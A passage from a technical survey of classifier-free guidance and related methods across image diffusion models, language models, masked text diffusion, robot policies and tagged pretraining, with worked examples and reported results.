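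Because autoguidance doesn't depend on labels, it also works for unconditional models. It lowered the FID of an unconditional EDM2-S from 11.67 to 3.86. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* adopted it as the default guidance method, and it is the label-free guidance used to reach the unconditional FID of 4.96 mentioned earlier. In that paper, training the reference model took about 0.05% of the main model's training compute, and using weaker models or earlier checkpoints as the reference gave stronger guidance.

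Autoguidance does less than standard guidance to make an image fit its caption, because both of its predictions already use the caption and differ mostly in quality. Karras and colleagues tried both kinds of guidance on DeepFloyd IF, a text-to-image model. Standard guidance simplified the style and layout towards a typical picture of the subject, while autoguidance kept more of the original style and detail. They suggest blending the two so that users can choose the balance. Autoguidance can be hard to apply in practice because developers of large image generators rarely release the early checkpoints that would make good references.

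### Errors must point the same way

To test what kind of bad reference helps, Karras and colleagues damaged two copies of a good model, EDM2-S (FID 2.56). They used the mildly damaged copy as the main model and the more heavily damaged one as the reference. The damage was either dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, or extra noise in the input image.

| Main model | Reference | FID of main model alone | FID of reference alone | Best FID with guidance |
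|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% dropout | 10% dropout | 4.98 | 15.00 | 2.55 |
| 10% more noise | 20% more noise | 3.96 | 9.73 | 2.56 |

Guidance repaired the damage almost completely when both copies had the same fault, but it gave no improvement at any strength when one had dropout and the other had extra noise.

Some algebra accounts for this. Let the main model's prediction be the truth plus an error e. If the reference makes the same error k times as strongly, the guided prediction is

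truth + e + w(e − ke) = truth + [1 − w(k − 1)] e

and the error disappears at w = 1/(k − 1). If doubling the damage doubles the error, k is 2 and the best strength is 1. Karras and colleagues found the best results at w = 1 for noise and 1.25 for dropout. But if the reference has an unrelated error f, the guided prediction is off by (1 + w)e − wf. The two errors don't cancel on average, so the expected squared error grows with w and it is best not to guide at all.

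The same algebra explains why autoguidance is consistent with the findings on fine-tuned models. In a model trained from scratch with label dropout, one network learns both predictions from the same images, so the unconditional prediction is likely to be blurry in the same places as the conditional one, but blurrier. Fine-tuning can damage the unconditional prediction in ways that it doesn't damage the conditional one, which gets 80–95% of the training examples. Guidance then adds the damage to the image instead of cancelling it. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues also distinguish their case from autoguidance for this reason, though they inferred the harm from finished images and did not directly compare the errors of the two predictions.

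The reference prediction in standard guidance thus has two requirements. It has to represent images in general, so that the difference between it and the conditional prediction reflects what is specific to the label, and its errors should be exaggerated versions of the main model's. A base model's prediction meets the first requirement well, while autoguidance drops that requirement and meets only the second.

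It's hard to predict which references will have the right errors. Karras and colleagues got no benefit from training the reference on less data. References made by artificially degrading an undamaged model did not work at all. When the main model ran at reduced numerical precision, using a copy at even lower precision as the reference did not help either.

### Weak predictions from inside the network

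Autoguidance needs a second model. *Guiding a Diffusion Transformer with the Internal Dynamics of Itself* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding a second output partway through the network and training it on the same denoising task. The early output's prediction is weaker because it has passed through fewer layers, and it takes almost no extra compute because the network runs those layers anyway.

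The position of the early output matters a great deal. The small model SiT-B/2 had an FID of 33.0 before any changes. Guidance from layer 4 lowered it to 19.0, but guidance from layer 10, close to the final output, gave 35.6, partly because the extra training task there made the model itself worse. In the larger LightningDiT-XL/1, the method gave an FID of 1.34 without an unconditional prediction and 1.19 when combined with standard guidance in a limited interval. This improvement suggests that the unconditional prediction contributes something that a weak labelled one doesn't.

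Zhou and colleagues also found that their guidance helps at high and middle noise levels and isn't needed at low ones. Standard guidance is harmful at high noise, where labelled and unlabelled images differ most in content, but their method compares two predictions for the same label, which don't have that difference.

Other methods take the weak prediction from elsewhere:

- *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) runs the same network a second time with dropout switched on, on the theory that this gives larger errors in the same direction. Given Karras and colleagues' failures with artificial damage, it may depend on the model.
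- *A Frozen Pixel-Space Diffusion Model Can Guide Itself with Its Own Samples* (2026) leaves a finished model unchanged and trains a small adapter on images the model generated.
- *Learning Representations to Guide Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) withholds a compact learned representation of the image from the weak prediction, and otherwise uses the same decoder and inputs for both.

The last of these papers argues that, in general, guidance amplifies whatever the weak prediction lacks. The weak prediction lacks capacity in autoguidance and depth in Zhou and colleagues' method. By the same reasoning, it lacks the label in standard guidance.

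### A random label instead of the null label

*No Training, No Problem* (Sadat, Kansy and colleagues, 2024) introduces independent condition guidance, which provides an unconditional reference without training the model for it. At each sampling step, the method runs the conditional model a second time with a randomly chosen label, such as "teapot" when the user asked for a malamute.

Like *Guided-TTS*, their argument uses Bayes' rule to write the conditional score for a label ŷ as the unconditional score plus ∇ log p(ŷ|z). If ŷ is independent of the image z, the gradient is zero and the two scores are equal.

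Averaging over random labels generally doesn't give the unconditional score, because the network learned what "teapot" means from real teapots, and its output doesn't depend on how the program picked the word. In the earlier example of dogs centred on −2 and cats on +2, the true unconditional score at x = 2 is about −0.005, because a sample there is almost certainly a cat. A random label is "dog" 80% of the time, with a score of −4, and "cat" 20% of the time, with a score of 0, so the average is −3.2. Random labels weight the class scores by p(c), whereas the true unconditional score weights them by p(c|z). The two weightings agree only at high noise, when the image contains almost no evidence of its class.

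Sadat and colleagues acknowledge that a noisy image paired with an unrelated label is unlike the training data, but they report no trouble from it in practice:

| Model | FID, standard guidance | FID, independent condition guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 20.13 | 20.05 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 5.56 | 5.50 |
| EDM2-XS | 3.36 | 3.35 |
| Pose-to-image model | 14.61 | 13.46 |

For EDM2-XS, standard guidance used a separate unconditional model, so the method can match that too. It also works with random numbers in place of a real label, even though no training image had such a label. On DiT-XL/2, random numbers gave the FID of 5.50 in the table, and random labels gave 5.55. One possible reason is that the wrong label affects a real network less than in the example. Once a photograph is fairly clear, the network can mostly denoise it from what is visible, whatever the label.

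If a random label can adequately replace the null label in guidance, the training spent on label dropout is wasted. Sadat and colleagues trained a DiT without dropout, guided it with their own method, and compared it with one trained at p_uncond = 0.1 and guided in the standard way. The model without dropout was better at every checkpoint. It reached the same FID with roughly 30% less training, and its FID was about 20% lower after the same number of steps.

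The same paper also tried keeping the label and giving the network a slightly wrong noise level for the second prediction. This lowered DiT-XL/2's FID from 15.49 to 6.39 with labels and from 48.67 to 29.03 without them. The second prediction evidently doesn't need to estimate the marginal distribution to be useful.

### Building guidance into training

Most of these methods run a network twice per step. Training the network to output the guided prediction directly avoids this. The older way to do so is distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate a trained model's guided output. Distillation takes two stages of training, and the original model still needs an unconditional mode.

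Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, do it in one stage. Rearranging the guidance formula gives

ε(z, c) = β ε̃(z, c) + (1 − β) ε(z), with β = 1/(1 + w)

so the ordinary conditional prediction is a mixture of the guided and unconditional ones. At w = 1 the mixture is half and half. There are no training examples for ε̃, but there are for the left-hand side. The program therefore lets the network's output stand for ε̃, mixes it with the null-label output, and trains the mixture to predict the noise. Each training iteration runs as follows:

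1. Draw an image, its label, some noise and a random β between 0 and 1.
2. With a probability of 10%, replace the label with the null label.
3. Run the network on the noisy image with the label and β.
4. Run it again with the null label and β = 1, without adjusting the network for this output.
5. Mix the two outputs in the proportions β and 1 − β, and adjust the network to reduce the mixture's squared error.

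A user then sets β at sampling to choose the guidance strength, and each step runs the model once. Fine-tuning DiT-XL/2 in this way for 2% of its original training gave an FID of 1.99, compared with 2.11 for standard guidance. A smaller DiT trained from scratch reached 9.04, compared with 9.72 for standard guidance. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the method did slightly worse than standard guidance, at 8.10 against 7.87. Each training update takes 19% longer.

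In *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance*, Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025) change the training target instead. They add ω times the current difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions to the true noise, and train the network to predict the sum. This difference grows as the network learns, so the final guidance strength is greater than ω. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026), which uses the method on ImageNet, shows that it is equivalent to a guidance scale of 1/(1 − ω), or w = ω/(1 − ω), so ω = 0.5 gives w = 1. Tang and colleagues' best model, SiT-XL/2, reached an FID of 1.34 with one network run per sampling step, compared with 2.06 for the same architecture with standard guidance.

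Both methods remove the null label from sampling but still train on unlabelled examples, and the number of them matters. Tang and colleagues varied the dropout rate in a small DiT:

| Share of labels dropped | FID |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.7 |
| 0.10 | 7.24 |
| 0.15 | 7.62 |
| 0.20 | 9.01 |

A rate of 0.05, lower than any Ho and Salimans tried, was clearly too low here. Errors in the unconditional prediction go into the training target, so these models may need more unlabelled examples than models that use standard guidance.

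Tang and colleagues also removed the null label and instead averaged the predictions for several real labels with equal weights. FID rose from 7.24 to 9.66, and from 6.49 to 9.03 in a small SiT. Equal weights don't account for which classes are more likely given the noisy image, and random labels have the same flaw. The results were still about as good as with standard guidance, so the null label helped but wasn't essential.

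Condition contrastive alignment, an earlier method for image generators that work token by token, has no null-label prediction in its loss. It fine-tunes a model to distinguish an image paired with its own label from the same image paired with a random label. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it lowered the FID of one such model, VAR-d30, from 5.26 to 2.54, while standard guidance lowered it to 1.92 and their own method to 1.91.

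*SCALE* (Hur, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which imitate guidance also inherit its distortions and can't exceed its performance. The lower FIDs above are evidence against a strict limit on performance, but the imitating methods did drive samples off the data in a two-dimensional test at high guidance strength. SCALE adds a contrast between the network's predictions for a real image and for one it generated, meant to point from the model's typical errors towards real data. The network learns the effect of both this contrast and standard guidance, so sampling again takes one run per step. Training still uses the null-label prediction to generate the comparison image and to supply the standard guidance term.

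In a model with built-in guidance, turning off external guidance does not give plain conditional sampling. *GuidanceNFT* (2026) points out that the model's output is already guided, which matters to developers who train it further on its own samples. Setting β to 1 returns Chen and colleagues' models to ordinary conditional predictions, but a model trained at a single fixed guidance strength has no such setting.

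## Guidance in language models and action policies

A language model produces probabilities for the next token instead of a noise prediction, but guidance needs only a small change to work with it. The program runs the model on the text written so far, once with the user's prompt in front and once without, and combines the two sets of probabilities:

p̃(token) ∝ p(token | prompt)^(1+w) / p(token | no prompt)^w

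This is the tilted density from the section on guidance strength, applied to one token at a time. In practice, programs work with logits, the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. They subtract each token's logit without the prompt from its logit with the prompt, multiply the difference by w, and add the result to the logit with the prompt.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens.

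| Token | Probability without prompt | With prompt | Guided, w = 1 | Guided, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.005 |

At w = 1, the raw weights are 0.4²/0.5 = 0.32, 0.5²/0.3 = 0.83 and 0.1²/0.2 = 0.05. Dividing them by their total, 1.20, gives the probabilities in the table. Token B's probability rises because the prompt makes it more likely. Token A's falls because A, though common with the prompt, is even more common without it. Lowering the sampling temperature, the usual way to make a language model less random, reduces A's probability less. For example, squaring the prompted probabilities and rescaling them gives 0.38, 0.60 and 0.02.

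Dividing by a small probability can make a rare token much more likely to be picked. If we add a fourth token with a probability of one in 10,000 with the prompt and one in a million without it, the program picks it less than 1% of the time at w = 1 but 37% of the time at w = 2. A network's estimates for such rare tokens are unreliable, so strong guidance can insert words that hardly fit.

Choosing tokens one by one also fails to produce the tilted distribution over whole texts, because the probabilities are rescaled at each step. *Progress by Pieces* (2025) notes the same failure in image generators that work token by token. Suppose a text's first word is "yes" or "no", each with a probability of 50% with or without the prompt. After "no" the prompt makes no difference, and after "yes" the next token has the probabilities in the table. At w = 3, the raw weights add up to 2.53 after "yes"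 and 1 after "no", so the tilted distribution would start with "yes" 72% of the time (2.53/3.53). The guided sampler starts with "yes" only half the time, because the two predictions for the first word are the same and later tokens don't affect that choice.

### Why language models need no label dropout

An ordinary language model learns an unconditional mode without the label dropout that an image generator needs. Developers cut training text into pieces of limited length, and many pieces begin in the middle of a document, so the model learns to continue text whose beginning is missing. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) used this in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* to apply guidance to existing models without extra training. For the unconditional prediction, they kept only the last token of the prompt and the text the model had generated after it.

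This works less well for models that always saw a label, such as CTRL. Chat assistants are an intermediate case, because only their post-training used a template. If the reference prediction were made without any of the template, guidance would exaggerate the assistant's manner along with the effect of the user's request.

### What guidance did for language models

Sanchez and colleagues tested GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models on nine benchmarks of question answering, common sense and sentence completion, mostly at w = 0.5 (1.5 in their notation). The table gives the percentage accuracy of the smallest and largest LLaMA models on six of these benchmarks.

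| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B | With guidance | LLaMA-65B | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 73.6 | 81.3 | 79.1 | 84.0 |
| ARC, easy (school science) | 52.5 | 58.9 | 79.7 | 84.2 |
| HellaSwag (likely next event) | 73.0 | 76.9 | 84.1 | 86.3 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 73.1 | 71.8 | 84.8 | 83.0 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 56.0 | 52.7 | 73.3 | 71.8 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 77.4 | 76.1 |

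On LAMBADA, the 7-billion-parameter model with guidance scored higher than the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which scored 77.9%. The paper calls the gains consistent except on WinoGrande and the harder ARC questions, but all four LLaMA models also got worse on BoolQ and TriviaQA. Guidance divides by how likely an answer is without the question, so some of the improvement on multiple-choice questions may come from removing a bias towards answers that are common phrases in any context.

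Guidance runs the model twice per token, so it uses as much computation as a model twice the size without guidance. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the two on five of the nine benchmarks. Guidance was better on two, and the larger model was better on the other two.

Longer outputs were more sensitive to the guidance strength. For programming, the researchers used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, and counted how many a model solved within one attempt and within 100. These are the results for CodeGen-350M, a small model for writing code:

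| w | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 0.25 | 11.4% | 18.9% |
| 0.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

With a single attempt per task, guidance raised the number of solved tasks by at most about one out of 164. With 100 attempts, every guidance strength lowered the success rate, because the model's programs became more alike and it no longer found rare correct solutions. The same loss of variety lowers recall in image generators. On arithmetic problems with written-out reasoning, weak guidance raised accuracy. Under strong guidance, the models still gave answers in a valid format, but their reasoning got worse and accuracy fell.

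For chat, Sanchez and colleagues compared the model's predictions under an edited system prompt, such as one asking for a sad response, with its predictions under the default system prompt instead of with no prompt. Both predictions then share the chat format, so guidance amplifies only the edit. At w = 2, people judged that the guided reply followed the system prompt better in 75% of comparisons. Its relevance to the user's question did not decline until w reached 3. The model, GPT4All-J, was weak by later standards and often ignored its system prompt, which left much for guidance to improve.

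*Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that guidance is not widely used for language-model inference, and applies it during reinforcement learning instead. One likely reason for its limited use at inference is that post-training now teaches chat assistants to follow their prompts, which adds no computation per token.

Image generators that work token by token widely use guidance. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) study what guidance corrects. They find that the strongest tendency in the predictions both with and without the label is to repeat the previous token, whereas the difference between the predictions mostly carries texture. They prove for small transformers that this tendency arises because texture is sparse in the images, not because training failed.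 If repetition adds the same bonus b to a token's logit with and without the label, b cancels in the difference. Guidance then amplifies the difference but leaves b unchanged, so repetition has less influence on which token is chosen. The benefit of autoguidance also depended on a fault shared by its two predictions.

### Text models that fill in masks

Masked diffusion models generate text by starting with a row of mask tokens, predicting all the masked tokens at once, revealing some of them, and repeating until no masks remain. In training, the network learns to predict masked tokens in ordinary text, where the masked fraction t is chosen at random between 0 and 1.

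Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, get the unconditional prediction from a masked diffusion model by replacing the prompt with masks. Because training already masks all kinds of token combinations, the model can learn to handle a fully masked prompt from ordinary text, without pairs of prompts and responses.

How often the whole prompt is hidden during training depends on its length. If each token is hidden independently with probability t, all k tokens of a prompt are hidden with probability t^k, which averages 1/(k + 1) when t is uniform between 0 and 1. This is 9% for a prompt of ten tokens, about the usual rate of label dropout, and 1% for 100 tokens. Most of these cases have a high t, so nearly all of the response is hidden as well. The network is therefore rarely trained on a hidden prompt with a mostly visible response, which is the input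 guidance requires late in generation.

The method nevertheless raised a 220-million-parameter model's scores on all eight benchmarks that Nie and colleagues tried. The largest gain was on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, where the score rose from 27.0% to 34.2%. The smallest was on PIQA, which tests common sense about physical objects, where the score barely changed (60.34% to 60.39%).

They then fine-tuned a model with 1.1 billion parameters on chat conversations and had GPT-4o grade its answers to open-ended questions. Without guidance, the model scored 1.32. With standard guidance, for which they fine-tuned both the conditional and the unconditional mode on the conversations, it scored 1.53. With guidance, it scored 1.60 when they fine-tuned only the conditional mode and relied on pretraining for the unconditional one. All three scores are close to the bottom of a ten-point scale,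 so the difference between 1.53 and 1.60 is weak evidence. But it agrees with the results of Phunyaphibarn and colleagues, whose fine-tuned image generators improved when the unconditional prediction came from the base model.

Other text models replace the missing prompt in different ways. *Simple Denoising Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. *Improving Text Style Transfer using Masked Diffusion Language Models with Inference-time Scaling* (2025) has paired data, so it uses ordinary label dropout and sometimes masks the whole source text during training.

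*What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (He, Rojas and Tao, 2025) derives the exact distribution that guidance produces for texts of one and two tokens, assuming perfect predictions. The samples follow the tilted distribution for one token but generally not for two, so the mismatch begins as soon as one token can depend on another.

Their one-token solution also shows that guidance makes words shared with other labels rarer as w grows, while words that occur only under the requested label keep their frequencies relative to one another. Suppose a one-word positive review is "good" or "film" with equal probability, and a negative one is "bad" or "film" with equal probability. If both kinds of review are equally common, guidance for "positive" at w = 1 lowers the share of "film" from 50% to 33%. If 80% of the reviews are negative, the share falls to 17%, although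 the positive reviews have not changed. Longer texts consist mostly of shared words, so a model that avoids them soon stops writing normal sentences.

Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026), in *Commitment Before Realization*, studied when guidance is needed. They gave LLaDA, a masked diffusion model trained to follow instructions, 13 sets of 200 prompts with checkable requirements, such as using certain words. For each prompt, they continued the same partly written text with guidance (w = 2) and without it. In every set, some prompts succeeded either way, some succeeded only with guidance, some succeeded only without it, and some failed either way. Moderate guidance could improve fluency, but stronger guidance could damage it.

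Where guidance helped, it often helped early. For each prompt, the researchers estimated the earliest point at which they could switch guidance off without reducing success by more than a small tolerance. Switching it off there did about as well as guiding to the end on all 13 sets, even with many words still masked. Finding that point took repeated trial completions, so the result does not give users a low-compute rule for when to stop.

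Their theory explains why guidance can also hurt. To a first approximation, one guided step changes the chance of success by

w × Cov(δ, q)

where δ is the difference between the two logits for each possible next step and q is the chance of success after that step. Guidance has no effect if the two predictions agree, or if all the available steps are equally promising. It does harm if it favours steps with a lower chance of success, and nothing in the formula for guidance prevents that.

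Image generators did better with guidance off at the start, when the noise is highest. However, the two findings rely on different metrics. FID penalizes the loss of variety caused by early guidance, whereas a success rate is unaffected if all the successful texts are similar. In *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026), a small network trained by reinforcement learning picks the guidance strength for LLaDA at each step.

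### Policies trained on good and bad actions

A policy is a model that chooses actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, based on what it observes. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to imitate recorded actions. If the recordings are not labelled for quality, the policy copies the average behaviour in them, including the mistakes.

Return-conditioned policies receive the total reward of the recorded episode as a label, and the user later asks for a high one. This label is crude, because a good move in an episode that failed for another reason counts as bad. The advantage of an action is more specific:

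A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the expected future reward if the policy acts as usual. A positive advantage means the action was better than the policy's average.

The numbers from the three-token example also work for actions. Suppose actions A, B and C make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the recordings and succeed 40%, 83% and 25% of the time. Half of all attempts then succeed, and the three actions make up 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 of the successful attempts, the same values as in the "with prompt" column.

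| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unconditional | 50% |
| With the label "success" | 60% |
| Guidance, w = 1 | 69% |
| Guidance, w = 3 | 80% |

The unconditional policy performs as well as the recordings, and the labelled policy performs somewhat better. Guidance improves performance further, towards the 83% achieved by always choosing B, but it cannot do better than the best recorded action.

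Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, turn this into a general method. They label an action as good if its estimated advantage is at least zero, hide this label 10% of the time and train a diffusion-type policy on all the data. Guided sampling then aims at

π(a|s) ∝ π̂(a|s) · p(good|s, a)^(1+w)

where π̂ is the unconditional policy. They prove that multiplying π̂ by any non-negative function that increases with the advantage gives a policy at least as good as π̂. The user can adjust w after training, whereas most competing methods fix the balance between imitation and reward beforehand and need a new training run for each setting.

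The theory does not explain why performance varied with w in their experiments. With a fixed threshold on the advantage, p(good|s, a) is either 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing. Performance may have varied because guidance acts on noisy intermediate versions of the action, as in the earlier example of outdoor dogs and cats.

The label can also be a place or arrangement that the recorded robot later reached, instead of an advantage. Guidance then favours actions that make reaching it more likely. The table gives success rates (%) in simulation for policies with no goal, with a goal, and with guidance at w = 2.

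| Task | No goal | Goal as label | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a point through a giant maze | 0 | 4 | 30 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a medium maze | 15 | 42 | 53 |
| Moving one cube, from camera images | 1 | 13 | 37 |
| Moving a point through a maze with teleporters | 0 | 46 | 41 |
| Solving a 4 × 4 button puzzle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guidance helped on most of the 24 tasks, but not where the labelled policy almost never succeeded because it lacked a useful strategy, as in the puzzle. Frans and colleagues tested the method only in simulation and do not present it as a replacement for full reinforcement learning. They credit earlier work by Ajay and colleagues, who applied guidance to whole sequences of states and actions using a model about 100 times larger.

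### Guidance on robots

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained a model for real robots with advantage labels. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, describe how it works:

1. The robot attempts a task, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. Sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
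3. A program uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action, and adds the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the robot model's input. Corrections by the operator always count as positive.
4. The robot model trains on all the data, with the advantage label missing 30% of the time.

The unconditional mode imitates a mixture of human demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, and this mixture changes with each round of data collection.

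The trained model made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes. Adding the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on the espresso and mixed-laundry tasks, and roughly halved the failures. These results are evidence for the labels more than for guidance, because the default was to condition on a positive advantage without guidance (w = 0). Amin and colleagues found that strong guidance pushed movements to the edge of what the model had learned and could make them too aggressive. They preferred to raise the threshold for a positive label so that only about 40% of attempts met it, or 10% for a simple laundry task that the robot did reliably but slowly. Where guidance was useful, they used moderate values of w, between about 0.5 and 1.5.

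*ALIGN* (2026) treats making the label and feeding it to the policy as separate problems. Its network predicts the label directly instead of computing a score and applying a threshold.

Most robot models also take an instruction, and guidance can make them follow it more closely, but the effect depends on which inputs the reference prediction omits. *CogACT2* (2026) randomly dropped both the instruction and the camera images in training. When tested in varied simulated scenes after training only on tidy ones, the model succeeded 70.7% of the time without guidance. Guidance with a reference that omitted only the instruction raised this to 74.0%, but omitting the images as well gave only 70.9%. If both predictions use the same images, their difference reflects the instruction alone.

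*GATS* (2024) masked the instruction in 2% of training examples, far below the 10% common for images, and reports consistent gains at w = 0.5. However, an agent's unconditional task is easier than an image generator's, because the agent still sees its surroundings while the image generator starts from noise.

*Failing Forward* (2026) replaces the unconditional reference with a model of failures. In the three-action example, actions A, B and C make up 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 of the failed attempts. Steering away from these failures at w = 1 gives a success rate of 79%, compared with 69% for steering away from the unconditional policy. The unconditional policy provides a weaker contrast because half of the behavior it imitates is good.

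### Errors that build up over a long text or task

A diffusion model adjusts the whole image at every step, so later steps can partly repair an early mistake. A standard language model cannot revise a token it has already generated, and a robot cannot undo some actions, such as spilling coffee. Each choice also becomes part of the next input, so a mistake can lead to situations that are rare in the training data. The conditional and unconditional predictions are both less reliable in those situations, and guidance multiplies the difference between their errors.

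Small risks per token matter more in long outputs. Suppose guidance raises the chance of a badly chosen token from 0.1% to 0.5%. The chance of at least one bad token then rises from 2% to 10% in a 20-token answer, and from 39% to 92% in a 500-token text, even without counting the effect of one bad token on the next. A guidance strength that works well on benchmarks with one-word answers may therefore be too high for an essay.

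Guidance also counteracts drift away from the prompt, which is one kind of error that builds up. As long as the text stays on topic, it contains much of the information in the prompt, so the predictions with and without the prompt are similar and guidance weakens. If the text drifts, the prediction without the prompt continues the drift, and the difference between the two predictions points back toward the prompt.

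Masked diffusion models can revise their text if the program allows it. In the experiments with LLaDA, masking some words again and refilling them corrected some of the texts that had failed to meet their requirements.

Similarly, the guarantee of improvement for policies is useful only while the new policy stays close to the old one. In practice, developers estimate advantages in the situations that appear in the recordings, but a strongly guided policy acts differently and ends up in other situations. An action that looks better everywhere in the data can still lead the robot somewhere the data do not cover. This is a reason to keep w moderate.

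Collecting new data addresses this more directly, because the robot learns from the situations it gets into. In one test, Amin and colleagues started a T-shirt in a position from which their earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, labelled by advantage and without human corrections, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

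## Quality and source tags in language-model pretraining

Developers who tag pretraining text have to decide how much of it to leave untagged. Keskar and colleagues tagged all of CTRL's training text, putting a control code at the start of every sequence, even those that began in the middle of a document.

A user can infer the code for an unlabeled text with Bayes' rule, using the text's probability under each code and how common each code is. Keskar and colleagues propose using this to find which part of the training data a text most resembles.

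Most later projects kept some untagged text in training. They differ in how much they kept, when they trained on it, and whether it was a random sample.

### Tagging sentences as good or bad

Korbak and colleagues tagged text by quality instead of source. They trained models with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, from scratch on 3.32 billion tokens. They wanted the models to produce less toxic language, less personal information such as email addresses, and less code that breaks Python's style guide. An automatic scorer rated each sentence of prose or line of code, and they compared standard training with five methods that use the ratings.

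| Method | How it uses the ratings |
|---|---|
| Conditional training | Puts a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line |
| Filtering | Drops documents with a poor average rating and repeats the rest to fill the training budget |
| Unlikelihood training | Lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences |
| Reward-weighted regression | Gives better-rated sentences more weight in the loss |
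| Advantage-weighted regression | Gives more weight to tokens in sentences rated better than the network expected |

In conditional training, a sentence gets the good tag if its rating reaches a threshold. For personal information and code style, a single detected fault was enough for a bad tag. Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents.

Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. As a rough test of general ability, the researchers also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. Only conditional training offered one of the best trade-offs between clean output and closeness to GPT-3 on all three tasks. Filtering gave cleaner code, but its models were the furthest from GPT-3 on both the code and personal information tasks.

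Tagging had little effect on the models' language ability. After fine-tuning on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the standard model averaged 72.1, the model tagged for toxicity 71.4, and the model tagged for personal information 72.5. Tagging did more harm to programming ability, and the tagged model solved fewer HumanEval tasks than the standard model.

Tagging from the start also worked better than tagging late. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training, 0.0018 with tags only in the second half, and 0.0023 with tags only in the last tenth. Part of the difference may come from adding new tokens to a trained model, which made its output noticeably worse for the first 100 million training tokens afterward.

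The researchers then ran ten rounds in which another language model wrote prompts to provoke bad output. The tagged models' average scores for toxicity and personal information stayed up to ten times lower than the standard models', but kept rising with no sign of levelling off.

The results for the worst single prompts are less favourable to tagging. For toxicity, the worst prompt produced an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the tagged one. But the tagged models did worse than the standard ones on personal information (0.058 against 0.036) and code style (0.71 against 0.41). The prompts that drew the most personal information from the tagged model were lists of email addresses. Training sentences with a good tag contained no detectable addresses, so the model had hardly ever been trained on a good tag followed by a list of them.

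### The 1% of sentences without a tag

Korbak and colleagues left the tag off a random 1% of sentences, or about 33 million tokens. Image generators commonly use label dropout at ten times that rate. They report that the untagged text brought the model slightly closer to GPT-3 and increased unwanted output only negligibly. They conjecture that GPT-3's text, which has no tags, would be unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged sentences.

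This is plausible because of how they measured closeness. For the two prose tasks, they put one good tag in front of each GPT-3 sample of up to 64 tokens and computed the probability the model assigned to the whole sample. A sample of that length often has two or three sentences, and only the first has a tag.

A model that fit this data exactly would assign 99% probability to a tag at the start of a sentence and 1% to all other tokens combined. Each missing tag would then add ln 100, or about 4.6, to the measured distance for that sample. If every training sentence had a tag, a missing tag would add an infinite amount. Unless the calculation excluded the tags, part of the improvement may therefore come from the model assigning more probability to sentences that start without a tag, rather than from modeling language better.

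Text generation also relied on the untagged 1%. For the prose tasks, the program started each sample with the good tag and then set the probability of both tags to zero, so the model generated every later sentence without a tag. Only the untagged 1% had trained it to do this.

Korbak and colleagues call these samples unconditional because they have no prompt, but every sample starts with the "good" tag. The toxicity score of 0.0011 therefore applies only to generation with that tag, and they did not report a score for generation without a tag.

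In theory, the model's untagged default should be no better than a standard model's. The 1% was a random sample that included bad sentences, so a model that had learned the training distribution exactly and started a text without a tag would write toxic sentences as often as they occur in the data. After that, its output would follow the mixture described in the section on missing labels. Measuring the real default would take only one more set of samples, generated without the opening tag and with both tags blocked.

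According to Korbak and colleagues, Google got good results on toxicity in its language model PaLM 2 with control tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open training dataset, notes that Google gave too little detail about the method. If the tagged documents were chosen at random, the untagged ones would still have included toxic text, and the improvement would depend on supplying a tag when generating.

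A tag can be plain text instead of a special token. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) rates 2,000-token samples for toxicity and adds the result to the text as either a raw score or an instruction in ordinary language.

### Source tags and an untagged final stage

Tagging by source needs no scorer, because most web text comes with a URL. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the name out for the last 10%, which they call the cooldown. The cooldown continued the same run, with the learning rate still falling on its original schedule.

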